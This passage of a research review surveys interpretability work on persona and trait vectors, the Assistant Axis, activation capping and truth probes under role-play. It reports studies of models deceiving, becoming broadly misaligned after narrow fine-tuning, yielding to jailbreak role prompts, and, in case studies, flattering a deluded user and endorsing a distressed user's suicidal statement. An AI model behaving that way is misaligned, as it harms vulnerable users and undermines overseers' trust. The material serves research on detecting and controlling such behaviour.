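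Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have existed even earlier, but the method can't extract them until the model writes readable continuations. Evil had reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens of training text, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. A vector's strength doesn't depend on how readily the model produces the trait on request, since vectors from checkpoints that rarely did so could steer as strongly as later ones.

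The early vectors also worked in the finished chat model, which had since gone through training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Training on example answers weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell during preference training. Vectors from the earliest usable point steered the chat model toward the right trait, even though their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

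Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer that later training uses traits formed in pretraining and does not create new ones. The results support this for their four traits, except that in a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version. The other traits transferred in that model.

Obedience can't explain these vectors, because the base model wasn't following an order, and the chat model had neither an order nor a description when the vector steered it. A contrast between descriptions does have its own version of $o$, since the words about harm stay in the context on one side only. But the kind of text seems to make little difference. For evil, vectors made from description, dialogue and narration raised the average score across all three kinds of text by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points, from an unsteered level of 1.6.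 The narration vector raised evil in dialogue more than the dialogue vector did (25.5 points against 18.8), but individual answers varied too much to support that ranking.

The same trait label can still cover different kinds of behavior at different points in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations by motive and found that cruelty for its own sake became more common early in training. Among the sycophantic continuations, evasiveness about a problematic view became rarer in OLMo but not in Apertus. A vector for evil made at one point in training may therefore represent a somewhat different evil from one made later.

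### Reading a trait nobody ordered

None of these results shows that a trait vector can detect when a model becomes rude without being instructed to. The user study by Karny and colleagues could have tested something close to this. Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for a companion that offers emotional support, predicted its traits, and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. A user who asks for a supportive companion may get a sycophantic one without having asked for sycophancy. But the study compared the predictions with the vector scores of the prompts, not with what the companions wrote. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits by this standard, which shows only that their predictions disagreed with the vectors. The researchers stored the conversations, so someone could still grade them to find out whether the predictions or the vectors were right.

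Steering gives some indirect evidence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) made an honesty direction from pairs of system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction, either to report a past failure truthfully or to deflect questions about it. They used logistic regression on the model's own responses, and the resulting direction was close to the difference of means. Steering with it also reduced dishonesty that the model had not been instructed to show. It suppressed deception in Among Us, a game that rewards players for deceiving one another, and restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on harmful examples. It also doubled the rate at which auditors discovered hidden behaviors that had been trained into models.

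Two of their steering methods also use the direction for reading. They compare each token's projection onto the direction with a threshold $m$, which comes from the instructed honest and dishonest responses, and change the token only if its projection is below $m$. Since these methods affected uninstructed dishonesty, at least some tokens in those settings must have fallen below $m$, and so resembled instructed dishonesty along the direction. Tokens from honest responses may have fallen below $m$ too, so a proper reading test would compare how often the methods intervened in honest and in deceptive responses. Work on the default assistant role has gone further by taking readings from conversations in which a model drifts from that role unprompted.

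In real conversations, the user may also have the trait, a difficulty that the recipe avoids. If a hostile user gets a civil reply, a vector that represented hostility anywhere in the conversation would give a false positive. To control for this, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, made two vectors for each trait, one from prompts that assign the trait to the model and one from prompts that assign it to the user, and subtracted the second from the first. Each contrast used eight instructions per side and 15 questions.

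Let $w$ be what the two vectors share, such as the vocabulary of hostility, and let $m_h$ and $u_h$ be the parts specific to a hostile model and a hostile user. Then

$$v_{\text{model}} - v_{\text{user}} = (m_h + w) - (u_h + w) = m_h - u_h$$

The subtraction removes the shared part, so a hostile model should score high on the new vector and a hostile user low. The vector still contains any trace of the instruction, because only the model's version tells the model how to behave. Zhong and Li also keep responses that the judge scores at least 50 for the trait. Applying that rule to the user's version would select cases in which the model answered hostility with hostility, and the two vectors would then share part of what the subtraction is meant to isolate.

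## Directions from instructed roles used to read unprompted drift

A direction computed from instructed roles can detect an unprompted change, at least when the change is as broad as a model ceasing to behave like an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three open models to play hundreds of characters and computed the direction separating those roles from the models' default behavior. They then took readings along this direction in conversations without a role prompt. The readings fell in some kinds of conversation and stayed high in others. It is less clear whether the readings reflect character or only style and subject matter, and most of the figures linking them to harmful replies come from instructed roles.

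### Vectors for 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. For the default assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, a fifth without a system prompt and the rest under prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

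GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the model played the role fully (never mentioning that it is an AI), partly (identifying as an AI but with some of the role's attributes) or not at all. A role got one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play, each only if at least ten responses qualified. Each vector is the average activation over the response tokens at the middle layer. Because a role could have two vectors, each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

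### Principal component analysis and the axis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the role vectors and $\bar r$ is their mean, the first principal component is the direction of length 1 that captures the most variation around the mean:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left((r_i - \bar r)\cdot u\right)^2$$

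The second component maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to $u_1$, and so on. When a few components cover most of the variation, the vectors lie close to a space of few dimensions. It took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama to cover 70% of the variation among role vectors. PCA uses no labels, so researchers have to interpret each component afterwards from the roles at its two ends.

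The first component ran from characters such as bard, trickster and ghost to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. Roles had similar positions on it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant's average activation was only 3% of the range from the nearer end, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine components. The PCA did not include default responses, so their position does not come from fitting the components to them. But it did include vectors from partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI. Splitting the responses by whether the model does this may therefore account for some of the first component.

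The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means. If $F$ is the set of fully played roles,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} r_i$$

At the middle layer, the difference of means had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means because the first component may represent something else in another model, as it seemed to in Llama 3.1 70B.

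The axis comes from an instructed contrast, but instructions contaminate it less than they contaminate a trait vector, because all the prompts for a trait give the same instruction, whereas each role has its own. If the role-specific parts were unrelated vectors of equal length, averaging 275 of them would leave a remainder only $1/\sqrt{275}$, or about 6%, as long as each one. The average keeps whatever the instructions have in common, including being told to be someone else. The effect of simply having a system prompt largely cancels, because four in five default responses had one too.

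### A parallel space of 240 traits

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as acerbic and dramatic, using the usual system-prompt recipe with five pairs of prompts per trait. The paper reports 2,400 responses for each side of a trait, but five prompts and 240 questions would give 1,200. The stated total of 912,000 responses for roles and traits together is also too small for 2,400 per side.

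A trait stayed in the set if the judge's scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100 in ten or more pairs. (The paper calls these "system prompt pairs", but there were only five of those per trait, so it presumably counts each pair once per question.) The rule is lenient, and nearly every trait passed. Taken literally, it also selects traits without filtering the responses to be averaged, so responses that ignored their instructions may have diluted the vectors.

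The first component of the trait vectors ran roughly from calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, impulsive and mercurial. A split between assistant-like and other behavior therefore also appears when both sides of the contrast use instructions and neither instruction names a character. A component for departing from the model's usual manner is close to what the Assistant Axis is meant to measure, but it contaminates a vector for a single trait, as it may in Feng and colleagues' vectors for nervousness and carelessness.

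### Conversations without a role prompt

To study unprompted drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user. The researchers wrote five user profiles each for coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. Kimi K2 then proposed 20 topics per profile. One profile describes a perfectionist graduate student who turns to a model late at night, and one of the student's topics is why minor feedback from an advisor is paralyzing.

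Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played these users in 100 conversations per domain with each of the three target models, for a total of 3,600 conversations of up to 15 turns each. The target models had no system prompt. For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of the replies across conversations and projected the average onto the axis.

The models stayed close to their default throughout coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved much closer to the role-playing end. This broad pattern held for every combination of target model and simulated user. However, Gemma also drifted in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

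The researchers then used an embedding of each user message, a vector representing its meaning, to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies scored low on the axis after users made emotional disclosures, demanded that the model reflect on its own processes or describe its experience, or requested a specific authorial voice. Replies scored high after bounded tasks, technical questions, requests for edits and how-to questions.

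Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, "drift" is a slightly misleading word. The regression can't settle this because messages within a conversation resemble one another, so the latest one carries information about earlier ones. Sending a message from late in a conversation as the first message of a new one would show how much the history matters.

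Users also prompted some of this movement. A user who asks for prose that is "rougher, more ironic", or who tells the model to describe what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out", is asking the model to perform. Emotional disclosure is the clearest case of spontaneous change, since the user wants help and doesn't specify how the model should sound.

### Character, style or subject matter

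None of the conversations had a role prompt, so a direction that recorded only the presence of one would have given about the same reading in all of them. The Assistant Axis must therefore capture something that can change without an instruction. This is the study's best evidence that a direction can transfer from instructed to spontaneous behavior.

The model's character may not have changed. When the researchers built the axis, every role answered the same questions, so subject matter canceled out. It doesn't cancel out in the conversations, where replies about code are compared with replies about distress. Bards and ghosts also write differently from analysts, so emotional or literary language might lower the reading of a reply that is suitable for an assistant. The decline during a conversation is better evidence than the gap between domains because the topic changes less, but a simulated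 user may become more emotional over time. A stricter test would compare two prewritten replies to the same message, equally warm in tone, with only one written in the voice of an AI assistant.

The trajectories are also averages over many conversations. They show that readings shift in a domain, but not how reliably a reading would identify which conversations contain a change in the model's behavior. Measuring that reliability would require behavioral labels for each conversation and a metric such as AUC.

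### Position on the axis and harmful replies

The figures on harm come from a separate experiment with instructed roles. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The farther the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models. Distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Among openings far from that end, the role mattered a great deal. Angel and demon were about equally distant, but demon led to more harmful answers.

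Each of these openings contained an instruction to play a role, and that instruction was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived. The correlation therefore shows that some instructed roles are riskier than others, and that the axis partly tracks which ones. It doesn't show that a model becomes more harmful when it drifts without being instructed to.

The evidence that drift leads to harm comes from three case studies. In one, a user became convinced they had found signs of consciousness in Qwen. The model hedged at first, but later dismissed the family's concern and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In the other two, Qwen and Llama presented themselves as a distressed user's special companion, and Llama eventually endorsed what amounted to a suicidal statement. The readings fell as the replies got worse. But the researchers had set up these conversations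 to elicit worrying behavior, and three chosen examples can't establish how often drift leads to harm. Grading the replies in the 3,600 simulated conversations would give a better estimate.

In a fourth case, the readings moved in the opposite direction. Qwen was told to play a broker who deals in insider information, and its readings started far from the assistant end, then rose back toward it as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier, but by then it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns. Ordinary requests can apparently undo much of an instructed role's effect, even though the instruction remains in the conversation.

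### Limiting movement along the axis

To keep models near their default, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and a minimum of $\tau$, the activation $a$ becomes

$$a \;\mapsto\; a - v\,\min(a \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 10 and the projection is 7, the formula adds $3v$, which brings the projection up to 10. If the projection is 12, nothing changes. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in both cases.

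They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections among the role and trait responses, and capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. The main test used 1,100 prompts that order the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, according to the paper. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

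Capping achieved this reduction without hurting capabilities, as measured by benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. The researchers used these same benchmarks to choose the layers and the minimum, so results on new tasks could be somewhat worse. The benchmarks also don't include fiction or role-play that a user legitimately wants, where one would most expect capping to do damage.

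The paper places the average default response at about the 25th percentile, which is also the minimum that capping enforces. A good share of ordinary responses must therefore fall below the minimum, and capping adjusts them at least slightly, although Anthropic describes the method as leaving most behavior alone.

The only test of capping on unprompted drift replayed the case studies with the same user messages. The capped models hedged about AI consciousness and encouraged the distressed users to seek contact with other people. A direction derived from instructed roles can therefore change uninstructed behavior, at least in these conversations. Capping along a random direction would have shown how much of the improvement depends on this particular axis.

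### The default assistant in other languages

A low reading doesn't always mean a model has left its default. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using translated prompts for 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one. Cosines between their English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

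Sampling noise explains little of the difference. Two independent Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, and two English ones had a cosine of 0.969. Correcting for noise of that size raises the Swahili figure only to

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969}} \approx 0.41$$

In all 30 other languages, the model's default state fell below the minimum calibrated in English. A monitor using that minimum would therefore flag ordinary Swahili replies as drift. The same kind of offset made Jain and colleagues' persona probes fail in a new setting, although there it came from the system prompt rather than the language.

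Steering depended much less on the language of the axis. Yoo and colleagues tested steering in nine languages, using a jailbreak prompt with instructions to play an amoral character. Steering toward the assistant reduced the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to as little as 22.9%. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than doing so along the English axis. Vectors pointing in quite different directions had similar effects, as with Braun and colleagues' prompt formats.

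### From broad character to a narrow trait

The Assistant Axis is a favorable case for transfer from instructed roles to unprompted drift. It lies close to the largest dimension of variation among hundreds of roles, and averaging over many different instructions removes much of what is specific to each. A sycophancy vector has neither advantage, so the axis's success in reading unprompted drift is weak evidence that an instructed sycophancy vector can be used to read spontaneous sycophancy.

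Distance from the default also doesn't show which trait has replaced it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, the judge and peacekeeper vectors had a cosine of 0.65 in Gemma despite their different effects on sycophancy, and much of that similarity is probably just their shared departure from the default assistant. Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's replies to the deluded user as sycophantic but did not measure sycophancy in them with a vector. They had 240 trait vectors and thousands of conversations, so they could have projected each reply onto a trait vector and compared the result with a judge's score for that trait.

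Mahadik and Skapars (2026) ran a test closer to this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They built a sycophancy axis from instructed roles such as yes-man, flatterer and people-pleaser on one side and critic, skeptic and blunt advisor on the other. They built a deception axis the same way, with roles such as spin doctor and whistleblower. They used the axes to classify the responses of Llama 3.2 3B on five sycophancy and five deception datasets, and repeated the work with Llama 3 8B.

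The axes separated the classes in the new datasets to a degree that Mahadik and Skapars call "non-trivial", though the strength varied by dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes trained on ordinary activations transferred well within a group but poorly between groups. Restricting the probes to the first three principal components of the role vectors improved transfer between the groups, though it sometimes lowered performance on the training dataset. Instructed roles therefore seem to contain some information about sycophancy in other settings, but the split suggests that no single reading direction covers all of it.

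The sycophancy test sets for these probes contained only 22 to 40 responses. With 20 responses in each class, a direction that carried no information would have an AUC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of samples, so modest transfer would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Simulated and real users

The instructions told the simulated users to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, to skip pleasantries, and to keep the conversation going whenever possible. A real person who wants help with a thesis has no reason to provoke the model, so the simulations may exaggerate how far and how often models drift. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results need a study with human users.

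The evidence from real conversations covers behavior, not activations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used 229 real-user conversations from the WildChat dataset in which the first undesirable reply came after the opening turn. It also cites earlier research finding that chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations with users who reported psychological harm. This behavior resembles the drift in the simulations, but nobody has measured activations along the Assistant Axis in those conversations.

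The stability in coding conversations may not extend to longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long sessions with models acting as coding agents. One of its measures is whether a model still obeys an instruction to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. A model can fail that test while remaining recognizably an assistant, so it could still score high on the axis.

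## What a role instruction changes inside the model

A model instructed to be rude may only be acting, and a vector made from its responses may represent the acting more than the rudeness. Drift along the Assistant Axis is evidence against this for one very broad direction, since the readings moved without a role prompt, but the objection still stands for narrower traits. The best evidence for it is that when a model plays a character with false beliefs, its output changes far more than its internal representation of what is true. However, traits may work differently from beliefs, and the assistant's usual manner may itself be a role, so instructed and spontaneous traits could still share internal mechanisms.

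### Personas with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models the personas of people from past eras. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether it also begins to represent the mistaken science of 1882 as true. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures such as Marie Curie and Thucydides and five were general types such as a Victorian spiritualist.

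For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 240 statements that are now known to be false. The persona would have accepted 120 of them (era beliefs) and rejected the other 120 (era falsehoods). One era belief for Darwin is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A model that became more credulous in general would rate both kinds higher, while one that adopted the persona's beliefs would rate only the era beliefs higher.

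The researchers induced the personas in four ways. The lightest was a system prompt describing the character. Another put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life into the conversation without naming the character. A third fine-tuned the model on 300 answers that another model had written in character. The last, Open Character Training, started from a short account of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that fit this account over its usual answers, then to produce self-descriptions written as the character.

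To read truth from activations, they trained a logistic regression probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and scored each new statement at its last token. If $s(x)$ is the probe's raw score for statement $x$, the calibrated score is

$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

which is 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. The lift is the change in $z$ after the intervention. Training can rotate the truth direction, so they retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model. The statements appeared in the user's turn, which means that the score describes how the model processes a claim it reads and not one it makes. Placing them in the assistant's turn gave similar results.

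### Large changes in output, small changes in truth scores

With the system prompt, Llama took on the character's identity in every answer to questions about its name, birthplace and era. A judge rated its answers to open questions about its worldview 59.0 out of 100 for being in character. With fine-tuning on answers, it gave the character's identity in 98.4% of answers and scored 86.8 on the worldview questions. The 32 biographical answers worked less well, at 50.4% and 30.4, and did best for famous people.

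Fine-tuning on answers raised the truth scores of era beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. In Llama, era beliefs ended at 0.43, while statements that are true today and that the persona would also have accepted scored 0.86. Era beliefs must therefore have started at about 0.38 in Llama. They probably started that high because superseded science sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood.

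For the system prompt and the biographical answers, Sturgeon and colleagues instead emphasize the change in the raw score for era beliefs minus the change for era falsehoods. Both kinds of statement generally scored lower with a persona, but era beliefs fell less. In Llama the difference was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.46 with the biographical answers. Raw scores are log-odds, so the system prompt cut the odds of "true" by a factor about 2.4 times as large for era falsehoods as for era beliefs. This selective effect still left the two kinds of statement close together and did not move era beliefs into the range of true statements.

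The raw difference of 0.86 can't be compared with the lift of 0.05, because raw scores have no fixed distance between true and false. For example, fine-tuning produced a raw difference of 0.93, larger than the system prompt's, but the difference was −0.03 with a retrained probe and the calibrated scale.

The wording of the statements may also account for some of the selective effect. The prompt for era beliefs asked Claude for superseded theories and common misconceptions, while the one for era falsehoods also asked for invented historical events. A persona that made scientific language more expected could favor the first group without making its content seem truer. In Llama, the difference was 0.88 for biographical facts about the right person and 0.67 for facts about other people, but these readings are weak evidence because they came from a layer where the probe couldn't tell true statements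 from false ones in the chat format. In Qwen, where the probe worked well in that format, the difference was 1.18 for facts about the right person and −0.27 for facts about other people.

### Character training and emergent misalignment

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the personas with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave broadly. They used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The Llama version gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. Its truth scores rose most for statements that deny historical atrocities (0.29) or praise the people responsible (0.27), and by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors.

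They also tested whether the models stood by false claims. They wrote the claim into a model's previous turn and challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Fine-tuning on answers | Open Character Training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift of false statements | +0.05 | — | +0.28 |
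| Lift of era beliefs minus lift of era falsehoods | −0.03 | +0.20 | — |
| False claims defended when challenged | 14.2% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Follow-up answers consistent with the false claim | 34.5% | 70.1% | 82% |

The dashes matter because the two measures of movement are not interchangeable. The study lists 0.124 as the lift for character training, but elsewhere gives the same number as the difference between era beliefs and era falsehoods at an earlier layer. By that difference, character training in Llama clearly moved truth scores more than fine-tuning on answers did. The contrast was weaker in Qwen, at 0.089 against 0.047.

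Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Only the retrained probe showed a matching fall in truth scores.

Emergent misalignment produced the largest lift. The result doesn't depend on retraining the probe, since the lift for atrocity denial was 0.48 with the original model's probe. The larger lift doesn't come only from more training either. When the researchers trained Llama to be Ada Lovelace on the same number of examples, the lift was 0.17 for era beliefs, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model's false statements. With fewer examples in Qwen, both lifts were close to zero.

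The two results are still not fully comparable, because the personas were scored on outdated science and the misaligned models on atrocities. Some of the statements about atrocities, such as one calling Hitler a visionary leader, express approval as well as a claim about fact. However, statements denying atrocities are only claims about fact, and their scores rose about as much.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview. As support, they report that the truth direction rotated more after emergent misalignment (cosine with the original of 0.58) than after fine-tuning on answers (0.97). However, the 0.97 comes from an earlier layer. In their later-layer comparison, fine-tuning on answers gave 0.82 and character training gave 0.40, a larger rotation than emergent misalignment caused.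 Rotation is therefore a poor measure of how far a model's beliefs have moved.

The challenge is also a common sycophancy test, so a model could abandon a false claim because it yields to users. Yielding to users doesn't explain the low figure for fine-tuning on answers, since those models defended 64.9% of true claims that the persona would have accepted. They seem to have treated the persona's errors as errors, often while staying in character. The high figure for emergent misalignment is harder to interpret because those models defended false claims of every kind at high rates, including ordinary factual errors whose truth scores had not changed.

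Similar output therefore does not imply a similar internal change. One model can assert a falsehood fluently and in character without representing it as much truer than before, while another does so after its truth scores have shifted considerably.

### What a truth score leaves open

The results from Sturgeon and colleagues don't establish that an instructed sycophancy vector captures only a performance, because they extracted no trait vectors and how truth scores relate to a trait varies by trait.

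A model instructed to call the clumsy poem from the first section wonderful may well represent that praise as false. A model that flatters the poet without an instruction may do so too, because flattery ordinarily means saying pleasant things one doesn't believe. The truth score should stay unchanged in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. It might separate a model that yields to please the user from one that the user has persuaded, since only the second should come to represent the user's claim as true.

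Rudeness involves no comparable belief. Whether a reply is rude doesn't depend on what the model represents as true, so a vector derived from instructed rudeness could capture what makes a reply rude even if the model is playing a part.

The acting objection is strongest for hallucination, because a model that invents a fact on instruction probably represents it as false. If so, a truth probe should give instructed inventions low scores and honest mistakes higher ones. That result would be direct evidence that instructed and spontaneous hallucination differ in something essential to the trait.

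### Questionnaire answers and conduct

Behavioral tests show a related gap between how a model describes itself and what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. Without a special persona, the questionnaire scores predicted behavior on the tasks poorly. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, where chance would give 50%. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all its associations ran in the human direction.

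They then added two personas, one agreeable and one with strong self-regulation. In humans, agreeableness is associated with sycophancy, and self-regulation with taking fewer risks. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model a moral dilemma twice, the second time with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. To measure risk-taking, they asked the model how many of 32 cards it would turn over when some carried a penalty.

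Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether the persona prompt was present. A coefficient of $\beta$ means that a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of the persona prompt being present by $e^\beta$.

| Persona | Coefficient for the matching questionnaire score | Coefficient for conduct in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
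| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

Across three wordings of the persona, a higher agreeableness score multiplied the odds by roughly 37 to 81, and a higher sycophancy score multiplied them by at most 1.4. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire models included six traits at once and the task models included a single measure, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

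A personality questionnaire uses much the same vocabulary as a persona prompt, which gives the model a cue that the sycophancy task does not. If the prompt describes the model as kind and cooperative, the obvious answer to an item about whether it is considerate is yes.

Instructions can still change behavior, despite the weak effect on conduct. The models were told to be agreeable, not sycophantic, and the prediction about sycophancy came from research on people. The openly sycophantic personas of Jain and colleagues made Gemma far more sycophantic, while the agreeable system prompt that Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 barely changed its choices. An instruction seems to affect the behavior it names much more than other behavior that accompanies it in people. A vector for instructed agreeableness might therefore have little effect on sycophancy, even if it steers the tone of a reply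 well.

### Personality scores from activations

Questionnaire scores also change when researchers reword the questions. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, replaced the questionnaire with a reading from activations. They collected responses under a prompt that promotes a trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. If $\bar h_{\text{pos}}$, $\bar h_{\text{neg}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{neu}}$ are the average activations, the position of the neutral responses is

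$$c = \frac{(\bar h_{\text{neu}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}}) \cdot (\bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}})}{\|\bar h_{\text{pos}} - \bar h_{\text{neg}}\|^2}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. A judge model scores the instructed responses for the trait, and the final score lies a fraction $c$ of the way from the negative average to the positive one. If those averages are 10 and 90 and $c$ is 0.4, the model scores 42.

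These scores varied less across ten sets of reworded prompts than scores from two questionnaires or from a judge reading open-ended answers. For extraversion in Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard deviation was 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for the questionnaires and 15.3 for the judge.

Ma and colleagues criticize questionnaires for confusing a performed persona with the model's own disposition, but their axis runs between two performed personas. The effect of this on the score can be estimated. Suppose a fully extraverted response differs from an introverted one by $t$, the order to be extraverted leaves a trace $o/2$, and the opposite order leaves $-o/2$. A neutral response that shows a share $\tau$ of the trait has no such trace. If $t$ and $o$ are perpendicular,

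$$c = \frac{\tau\,\|t\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|o\|^2}{\|t\|^2 + \|o\|^2}$$

With no trace of the instructions, $c$ equals $\tau$, as it should. A trace of them moves scores toward the middle. If the trace has the same length as the trait component, a model with none of the trait scores 0.25 and a model with all of it scores 0.75.

Some results fit this. In Llama 3 8B, the judge gave the open-ended answers 12.1 for neuroticism and 97.7 for conscientiousness, while the activation method gave 32.1 and 86.6, but agreeableness was about 95 with both. The same compression would make scores look more stable, but with equal lengths it would only halve their spread. The spread for extraversion fell about sixfold, so the method probably also removes some noise.

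Stability doesn't show that the score measures a disposition, and Ma and colleagues tested no behavior beyond the answers they scored. Researchers could test this with the tasks Han and colleagues used. Ten of the 12 models in that study have open weights, so researchers could measure agreeableness from each model's activations and see whether that measurement predicts yielding to a user better than a questionnaire does.

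### The assistant as a role

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns during pretraining to simulate the many people and characters in its training text. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. This account differs from the acting objection, which depends on the model having a real character behind the part it plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah consider their account useful but are unsure how complete it is.

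On this view, the model is always playing a character, whether it is helping politely or being rude on instruction. If it becomes rude without being told to, something in the conversation or its training has made a ruder character more probable. An instruction also makes that character more probable, and both would work through the representations that the model uses for rude people in general. A vector derived from instructed rudeness would then be a reasonable way to find what drives spontaneous rudeness.

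Several findings support shared representations. Marks and colleagues cite sparse autoencoder features that respond to sycophantic or sarcastic people in pretraining text. Activating these features makes the Assistant behave the same way. They also cite work on GPT-4o in which steering with one feature increased or reduced emergent misalignment more strongly than steering with any other. That feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The original work on persona vectors found that system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data all move activations along the same trait directions.

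*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Williams (2026) recounts in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers made vectors for 171 emotions from short stories. The model had one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. It reused both sets for the Assistant, the user, role-played characters and characters in stories.

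The reuse doesn't fully support the reply. A direction that responds to anger in any speaker shows that the model has a general concept of anger, which it would need both to portray an angry stranger and to respond angrily itself. Williams argues that current experiments don't adequately separate emotion-like states from role-play or from attributing an emotion to someone. Marks and colleagues also note that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those formed later, in which case researchers would find mostly the shared ones.

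Their account is also compatible with the acting objection. A model told to be rude might replace the Assistant with a rude character, or it might keep the Assistant and have it play a rude one. Spontaneous rudeness would resemble the first case but not necessarily the second.

Research on inoculation prompting suggests that the distinction matters. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but training it on the same code with prompts that ask for insecure code does not. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code on request is evidence of a helpful assistant, while writing it unasked is evidence of a malicious one. On their account, an instruction changes what a behavior implies about the character, even when the output is the same. Truth scores also move only slightly under prompted role-play, which fits an assistant playing Darwin better than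 one that has become him.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

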